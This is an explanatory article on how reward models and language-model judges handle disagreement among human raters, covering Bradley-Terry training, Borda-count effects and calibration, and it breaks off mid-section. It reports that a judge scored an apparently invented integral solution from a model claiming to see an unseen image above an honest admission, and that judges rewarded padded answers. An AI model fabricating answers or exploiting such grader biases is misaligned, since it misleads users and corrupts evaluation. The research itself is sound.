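# How well reward models and language-model judges reflect differing human preferences

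## How human ratings become an automated grader

Reward models and language-model judges are automated graders, which score a language model's output in place of a person. Developers use them because human ratings cost too much and take too long to collect for the number of answers involved in training and testing a model. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give each answer a single number. A language-model judge is a language model that receives a question, one or more answers, and written instructions for rating them. Both are meant to reflect what people prefer, which is harder when people's preferences differ.

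Human raters often disagree about how good an answer is, and the outputs they disagree on are called contested outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models the request "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. The answers clustered around two ideas, time as a river and, less often, time as a weaver. Suppose one answer is "Time is a river that will not carry you back" and another is "Time is a weaver who shows us only the wrong side of the cloth". Some readers will like the river for its plainness and find the weaver overwrought, while others will have seen the river metaphor too often. Neither group is mistaken, which makes the answers hard to score. Giving both the same middling score would match almost nobody's opinion, and giving the river a higher score would favor one group.

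### Collecting preferences

Trained graders start from preference data, a record of which answers people chose over others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors to provide this data for the InstructGPT models. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task. This rate was typical of the period, as *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between annotators in the early papers at 65–75%.

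Builders of newer datasets gather several opinions on each pair and then filter out some of the disagreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for rejecting both. The team kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into one label. If five people compare the river with the weaver and give −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3, the team keeps only the last three scores, so the label is +2 in the weaver's favour and doesn't reflect the two people who preferred the river. The public release includes pairs whose average rounded to zero, but the team did not train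 reward models on them.

After this filtering, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute part of that figure to the filtering, so it is a poor measure of how much people disagreed before it. They dropped divided pairs because wide disagreement suggests that the task is overly subjective or that some annotators missed something important. That reasoning seems right for coding questions, but much less so for judging a metaphor.

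Language models can also supply the ratings. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for storytelling whose preference labels came from models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet. Several models voted on each comparison, and the researchers kept only the comparisons with high agreement, which is an odd choice for storytelling, where tastes differ.

### From comparisons to a reward

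To build a conventional reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer, which produces the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, the reward *r*. They then train it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In words, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's, and an S-shaped curve converts that gap into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward does not change these probabilities.

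Suppose that early in training, the model gives the river a reward of 0.8 and the weaver 0.2, but a rater chose the weaver. The formula gives that choice a probability of 35%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so less probable choices produce larger losses. To reduce the loss, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the weaver's reward and lower the river's. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has rated. The formula includes a reward for each answer but no information about the reader, so when raters disagree, training can only push the two rewards closer together.

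Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique before they give a score. Wang and colleagues trained both generative and conventional reward models on their data. On RM-Bench, a test of whether graders pick the right answer from a pair, their best generative model scored 84.2% and their best conventional one 82.4%. The generative model needed more than 100 times as much computation for each score.

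### Prompting a judge

A language-model judge can work without any preference data of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer on a scale, for example out of ten. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which helps a great deal with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single-answer grading can miss small differences.

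A judge's ratings depend heavily on the criteria in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried one prompt for rating overall quality and another with a rubric of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The rubric's three criteria don't determine whether a metaphor describing time as a river is better than one describing it as a weaver.

The order of the answers also matters more than it should. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. To correct for this, they asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise. They also padded 23 answers with reworded copies of lists the answers already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

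### What developers do with the scores

One use of an automated grader is to steer training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The human feedback may be quite indirect. In the RLHF run that *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, supplied every reward, and the developers collected no new human labels. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used a generative reward model that compared every pair of answers the model had written to a prompt. Developers rarely use the raw score alone. Both runs adjusted rewards for length, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses could grow rapidly without such an adjustment. Developers can also use a grader without changing the model, by generating several answers to the same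 request and keeping the one with the highest score.

The other use is scoring finished models. *RRC* (2026) evaluated its trained models on AlpacaEval2, ArenaHardV2 and WildBench, three chat benchmarks in which a language-model judge rates the answers. Papers often use automated graders for both training and evaluation. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against their English-language reward model, Llama's score on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. If the reward model and the judge shared an idiosyncratic preference, training toward it would have counted as progress.

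### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers often ask whether a grader is "calibrated to human preferences", and they can mean quite different things by it.

*Agreement with the average* is how closely a grader's scores follow the mean human rating. Jiang and colleagues use "agreement" in this sense, comparing graders' scores with the mean of 25 people's ratings. The usual measure is a correlation. A rank correlation such as Spearman's compares only how two sets of scores order the answers. It is +1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and 0 if they are unrelated.

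*Calibration to the distribution* means that a grader's stated probabilities match the shares of people who hold each preference. If 60% of people prefer the river to the weaver, the grader should give the river a probability of 60%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) considers a version of this, asking whether the spread of a judge's possible verdicts reflects the diversity of human opinion.

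*Individual fit* is how well a grader predicts the ratings of one particular person.

A made-up example with five raters shows how these differ. The raters score four metaphors for time from 1 to 5, and a reward model scores the same four.

| Time is… | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve | Average | Grader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a river | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| a weaver | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
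| a landlord | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| a slow leak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 | −2.0 |

The grader puts the metaphors in the same order as the average, so its rank correlation with the average is 1. Its correlation with each person's own ranking is 1 for Ana and Ben, 0.8 for Chloe, −0.8 for Eve and −1 for Dev, whose least favorite metaphor it ranks highest. The mean across the five people is 0.2.

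The reward model's probabilities are also wrong. It scores the river 4 points higher than the slow leak, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 98% chance that a reader prefers the river, but only three of the five readers do. Dividing every reward by ten would lower that figure to 60%, but it wouldn't help Dev because the ranking would stay the same. No single set of scores can fit both Dev and Ana, because they rank the four metaphors in opposite orders.

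Shannon entropy is one measure of how divided a set of ratings is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the scores, where *p* is the share of raters who gave each score. It is zero when everyone gives the same score, and on a five-point scale it peaks at 2.32 bits, when all five scores are equally common. Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so the slow leak, which readers either love or hate, gets only 0.97 bits, while the weaver, with one vote for each score, gets the maximum.

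Krippendorff's alpha summarises agreement across a set of items. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means raters disagree more than they would by chance. Ana and the others have an alpha of about −0.15 in the version that counts larger gaps between scores as greater disagreement.

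Real data can show the same pattern in a milder form. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared the quality of written arguments. A judge's choice matched the majority's 72% of the time, but any two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and alpha was 0.118. On a task like that, a judge can match the majority well and still match many of the individual people poorly.

Most tests of graders don't separate the three meanings. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, for instance, used the common measures, which are correlation for ratings and accuracy for pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grader picks the answer that people preferred. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides a large set of such pairs, built from 16,038 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models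 and picks the better answer. Because each vote comes from one visitor, a grader that contradicts it may be wrong, or may have picked the answer that most other visitors would have chosen.

### The 80% figure and its qualifications

Much of the confidence in language-model judges comes from a 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4's choices matched theirs in 85% of comparisons, while the people matched one another in 81%. On this measure, GPT-4 predicted a person's choice as well as another person did.

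Those percentages leave out ties. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdicts counted as ties when they changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first round of questions, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. The 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. Some of the excluded third must be pairs that were hard to separate, where differences of taste would matter most. Agreement also rose with the quality gap between the models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Some of the 2023 models were weak, and being able to tell GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B doesn't show that a judge can choose between two good metaphors.

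*MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by chatbots, still cites the 63% and 81% figures as reference points for its own judges. Later studies give reasons for caution, including how judges handle ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. It reversed the human preference 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that counted the relevant facts in each answer.

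A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human scores without matching them. A judge that scores everything one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

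A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. Judges do well when they can check an answer against a known solution. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, matched human labels of right and wrong in 92.67% of 300 cases. Without a known solution, correctness can be hard to judge. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where the judge must pick the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o scored about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Graders have since improved, and Wang and colleagues reached 78.6% in 2025 by averaging 32 scores from a generative reward model.

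Agreement with humans is weaker on open-ended expert work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts judge each of 100 samples. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with the expert majority 50% of the time (kappa 0.08), and a panel of three model judges agreed 69% of the time (kappa 0.30). Larger panels do not always do better. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and found that one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences matched the human labels better than a majority vote of eight untrained judges.

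## How a reward model turns a divided vote into one score

Suppose 60% of readers prefer the river metaphor and 40% prefer the weaver. What a reward model learns from this split depends on how many people the developers ask and how they use the answers.

If one person judges each pair, the dataset will contain a single choice, with a 60% chance that it favors the river, and nothing will mark the pair as contested. If five people judge each pair and only the majority's choice is kept, the river wins 68% of the time. For pairs like this one, almost a third of the labels would contradict what most readers think, even though no rater made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe majority voting as the standard way to combine labels in *Diverging Preferences*. Ties often disappear at this stage too, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for them.

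If the developers keep every vote for training, the loss is lowest when the river's reward is 0.41 higher than the weaver's, which the formula converts to 60%. A larger gap would fit the votes for the river slightly better but the votes for the weaver much worse. At a gap of 3, for example, the average loss would be 1.25 instead of 0.67.

If the developers keep only a majority label for the river, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. In practice, other pairs limit the gap because the same weights score every answer. This also makes asking one person per pair less harmful than it sounds, since some of the votes across thousands of similar pairs will go the other way and keep the gap down.

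### Two populations with the same votes

Keeping every vote preserves the 60:40 split but not the reasons for it. Two populations could both split about 60:40 between answers A and B for different reasons. In a divided population, 60% of people favor A by a margin of 3 and 40% favor B by the same margin, measured in the same units as the reward. With a margin of 3, each person picks their favorite about 95% of the time. In a lukewarm population, everyone favors A by 0.37.

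A random member of the divided population picks A with probability

0.6 × 0.9526 + 0.4 × 0.0474 ≈ 0.5905

and the matching gap in reward is ln(0.5905 / 0.4095) ≈ 0.37. In the lukewarm population, every person picks A with that same probability of about 59%. The two populations produce the same votes, so a reward model trained on either one will learn the same gap of 0.37. Collecting a million more votes would only measure the 59% more precisely.

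The difference matters to a developer deciding what to do with A and B. Hardly anyone in the lukewarm population would mind getting B instead of A, but giving everyone A in the divided population would badly let down 40% of people. In both cases the reward model learns only a small gap in score, though later training can amplify it until the language model nearly always produces A.

This problem extends beyond the numbers above. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a dataset omits who cast each vote, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same vote shares.

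### Which answer wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when votes depend on "hidden context", Bradley-Terry training on the pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any reward.

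With only two answers, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, which can be the answer with the lower average benefit. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If everyone votes for the answer that benefits them, A still gets 60% of the votes and the higher reward, because each vote records which answer a person prefers but not how much they gain from it.

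In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

With three or more answers, the Borda winner can also differ from the majority's choice. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, most people prefer A, but B has the highest Borda score.

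| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest Borda count, so a reward model would score B highest. Without C, A would have won, so including an answer that is nobody's favorite changes which one the reward model scores highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this as a known weakness of Borda count. It also says the comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

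Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons will order answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The model's order can differ from the order of average benefit when some answers matter far more to certain people than other answers do. An answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings, so an answer that somebody desperately needs gets little more credit from that person's ranking than one they mildly prefer to most of the others. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

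Training the reward model to predict people's ratings doesn't fully solve this problem, because people use rating scales differently. With enough data, least-squares regression on ratings does converge to the average rating. But if one person's 5 means "fine" and another's means "the best I have ever read", the average of their ratings isn't an average of how much they benefit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

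Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed instead that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs a probability for each of several possible scores. They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when the researchers combined the two. The model had therefore detected the conflict between the criteria, even though it had no labels showing which one each rater had used.

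### When everyone must get the same answer

Averaging can still make sense when a developer needs one answer for everybody. A chatbot can offer Ana the river and Dev the slow leak, but a company that writes a single policy on which medical questions its chatbot will refuse can't satisfy both sides, and following the majority is a reasonable way to choose. Halpern and colleagues, who favor representing several viewpoints, accept that a shared standard may exist for objectives such as safety. They also limit their method to a small number of viewpoints, partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

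Averaging also reduces random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that pooling ratings works when raters agree on what they are judging, hold stable views, and can express them accurately. Disagreement is then mostly noise, and the average of several ratings is closer to the truth than a single rating. They think many ordinary comparisons meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better.

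A developer who needs one answer still has to choose which average to use. In the Pell Grant case, telling students about the grant has the higher mean score, but the majority prefers leaving it out. Using the mean seems clearly better there, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme preferences want something harmful. A developer might instead care most about the least satisfied person. Of the four metaphors that Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve rated, the river has the highest average, but Dev gave it a 1. The landlord is the only metaphor that nobody rated below 2, so it would be the safest choice for a textbook that all five have to use.

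The case for a single answer is also a weaker defense of current reward models than it appears, because a developer can follow the majority and still record its size. A conventional reward model gives the developer one number, which could mean that people disagree or barely care.

### What raters disagree about

How much this matters depends on how often raters disagree and why. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets built largely from requests that people sent to chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. NVIDIA left the most contested pairs out of the original release of HelpSteer2, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings and restored those pairs.

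A pair of answers counted as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator had declared a tie or expressed only a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one other strongly preferred the alternative.

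The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How long and detailed to be | 38% | 44% |
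| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
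| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | How much an error matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Length caused the most disagreement. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Aesthetic taste, which divides readers of the river and the weaver, was a factor in fewer pairs. In one of these, a user asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both answers complied.

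Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. But identifying the causes takes some judgement. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### How graders score the split pairs

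A well-calibrated reward model would give two answers similar scores when people are split over which is better, and very different scores when people agree. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They also tested two larger public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. All the models date from 2024.

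The reward models scored pairs of answers that divided annotators much as they scored pairs on which annotators agreed. One of the models was trained on combined labels and predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer and 1.34 points when they were strongly split. The average difference was 0.86 points when most annotators called the pair a tie.

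The researchers also measured whether a small gap was a useful sign of disagreement. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly split pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the size of the gap gave no useful warning that people disagreed. The same models did adequately on the usual test, matching individual annotators' choices 64–68% of the time.

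Majority labels explain only part of this. When Zhang and colleagues trained their MultiPref model on every individual vote, its average confidence fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The model became less confident overall but no better at identifying contested pairs. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote should learn to give nearly equal scores to two answers that split voters evenly. But these models evidently hadn't learned to predict from the text of two new answers whether people would disagree about them.

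A language-model judge given the prompt from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, showed a similar pattern. The judge could declare a tie, and an ideal judge would do so more often when people disagree.

| How annotators voted | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split | 73.8% | 57.3% |
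| Strongly split | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Picking the majority's choice can be reasonable when a vote splits 60:40. It becomes a problem when the judge consistently favors one side of a question on which reasonable people differ, because developers who chose the other side will get lower scores for it.

For example, when MultiPref annotators disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It also preferred refusals that recommended professional help to refusals that didn't in 77% of comparisons. Refusals that plainly stated that the model could not comply lost 71% of their comparisons.

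Clarifying questions also scored poorly. When a request is ambiguous, a model can ask what the user means or answer several interpretations of the request. Zhang and colleagues took ambiguous requests from the CocoNot dataset and had a judge score both types of response out of ten. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Some users would surely prefer the question, especially if the alternative is a long answer mostly irrelevant to them.

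The same preferences affected an established benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict disagreement and used it to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six ambiguous cases, a model asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. These are small samples, and the answers came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

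One of the 50 prompts linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo said it could not view images and asked the user to type out the expression, and the judge gave it a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and solved an integral, and the judge gave it an 8. If Claude could not open the link either, the judge scored an invented answer above an honest one, and differences in taste explain little of the gap.

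Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. That seems sensible for refusals, where keeping such prompts penalizes developers for being cautious. It would work badly for creative writing, because the remaining prompts would be those on which readers' tastes hardly differ.

### Telling error from taste

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to preference because they could see a plausible reason for the disagreement in the answers. This doesn't show that the annotators had firm preferences. Two people may disagree about a long answer and a short one because one always prefers brevity, or because both found the choice difficult and would have answered differently the next day. Asking the same people again would show which explanation is right.

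Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what repeat questions can reveal. A 50:50 vote may come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, from people who all choose more or less at random, or from people who consider the answers equal and would have called a tie if the form had allowed it. If each vote is anonymous and raters have to pick a winner, the data will look the same in all three cases.

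Repeat ratings identify the firm tastes. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people disagree about a pair, and D_same the chance that one person contradicts their own earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues proved that

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

where τ measures stable differences between people, from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split between people who never change their minds). The divided and lukewarm populations from earlier show how this works.

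| | Divided population | Lukewarm population |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people disagree | 48% | 48% |
| One person contradicts themselves | 9% | 48% |
| Stable differences (τ) | 0.79 | 0 |

Repeat ratings can't distinguish people who choose at random from people who are indifferent, but a "no preference" option can. Saravanan and colleagues therefore recommend using both. They tested their method only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that a person's two answers to the same question are independent given that person's taste, so raters who remember their first choice and repeat it will seem to have firmer tastes than they do.

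The few experiments with real repeat ratings suggest that people contradict themselves quite often. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better but 59% when they had called it slightly better, so a slight preference is weak evidence of what someone will prefer a few days later. Some of the changes were probably switches to "about the same" rather than full reversals. Because each participant judged answers to their own questions, the experiment doesn't measure disagreement between people and can't be used to calculate τ.

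Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. When one person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. Those scores are hard to explain by taste. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That looks less like carelessness, because a person could reasonably see the answer as balanced one day and evasive another.

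Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' errors aren't random, so averaging more raters may not cancel them out. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

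This result has at least two other possible explanations. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which would produce some of the correlation. And people who rate prompts as less harmful may have more permissive views. If so, filtering them out removes a real difference of opinion along with the errors. The researchers say it is an open question whether this kind of filtering would improve reward models.

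Consistency is also an imperfect test of whether raters disagree because of taste. If vague instructions lead one rater to always read "helpful" as "informative" and another to always read it as "emotionally supportive", both will be consistent, but clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement. Conversely, a change of mind isn't always an error. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated the same images twice, six months apart. The two sets of scores agreed moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54), and the researchers thought the annotator had become more discerning, though with only one annotator it's difficult to rule out ordinary noise.

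In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The researchers interpret this as indecision. If so, some of the disagreement in preference data comes from people who found it hard to choose between the answers, as in the lukewarm population, rather than from people with opposite tastes.

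The share of disagreement that comes from error rather than taste probably varies a lot between tasks, and nobody can calculate it for most datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same answer by the same person. They suggest having raters repeat a small subset of items, which would give at least a rough estimate and cost far less than repeating everything.

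## Whether weaker agreement on contested answers is the graders' fault

For their Infinity-Chat dataset, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare the two answers in each of 500 pairs. They found that graders' scores correlated less with the average human ratings on contested answers than on the full set. This correlation can fall even if graders score contested answers as well as any others, because it also depends on which answers are included and how many people rated them.

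### Narrower ranges give lower correlations

Suppose a grader's score is the average human rating plus some random error. If the averages run from 1.5 to 4.8, the error will rarely hide the difference between the best and worst answers. If every average lies between 2.7 and 3.3, the same amount of error will scramble the order. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula gives its size:

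r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here *r* is the correlation on the full set, *r′* is the correlation on the subset, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of the human averages in the subset divided by their spread in the full set. The formula assumes that the grader responds to quality in the same way and makes errors of the same size in both sets. For example, if *r* is 0.40 and the spread halves, *r′* is about 0.21, even though the grader has not changed.

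Contested answers tend to have average ratings in a narrow range. On a five-point scale, ratings with the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits average exactly 3. Ratings that average 4 can't exceed 1.94 bits, and ratings that average 4.5 can't exceed 1.37. Jiang and colleagues picked out contested answers by choosing those with the highest entropy, so they were likely to get answers with middling averages. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar tendency in expert ratings of summaries' coherence. Experts agreed more about summaries with a median rating of 1 or 5 than about those in between, where only about 60% of ratings matched the median.

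For pairs of answers, the link is even tighter. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement about a pair as

1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

which works out to half of 1 minus the winning margin, where the margin is a share of all votes. A 13–12 split scores 0.48. A pair that all 25 people called a tie would score 0.5, the maximum, even though nobody disagreed about it. The "most divided" pairs are really the pairs with the closest votes, so their average preferences are nearly always close to zero. (There can be exceptions, because some people prefer an answer strongly and others only slightly.)

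This allows an estimate of how much of the drop is mechanical. If the average preferences for the 500 pairs follow a bell curve centered on zero, keeping the 65% closest to zero cuts their spread to about 51% of the original. The table compares the correlations the formula predicts from this narrower spread with those Jiang and colleagues observed. The last two rows use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts an answer's text, as the score.

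| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | Predicted, 325 closest votes | Observed, 325 closest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Skywork 27B reward model (first version) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Tulu 3 70B, perplexity | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

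These predictions are rough because they assume a bell curve and use a formula for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, while the published values are rank correlations. Still, range restriction could plausibly account for most of the drop. The four reward models all did slightly worse than predicted and the two language models slightly better. This may mean that reward models really are weaker on close votes, but the differences are too small to be sure.

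Jiang and colleagues also tested answers of similar quality, which they selected by removing answers with unusually high or low average ratings. This filter is designed to narrow the range of average ratings. If those averages follow a bell curve, the strictest version of the filter removes about 18% of answers and would by itself lower a correlation from 0.40 to 0.29.

### How noisy the human average is

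An average of 25 ratings only estimates the whole population's average, and another 25 people would give a somewhat different result. Even a grader that predicted the population's average exactly wouldn't correlate perfectly with the average of one sample. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

The ceiling depends on single-rater reliability, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in individual ratings that comes from real differences between the answers' averages. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

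kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The noise ceiling is the square root of this. Two made-up values of ρ show how much it can vary with 25 raters.

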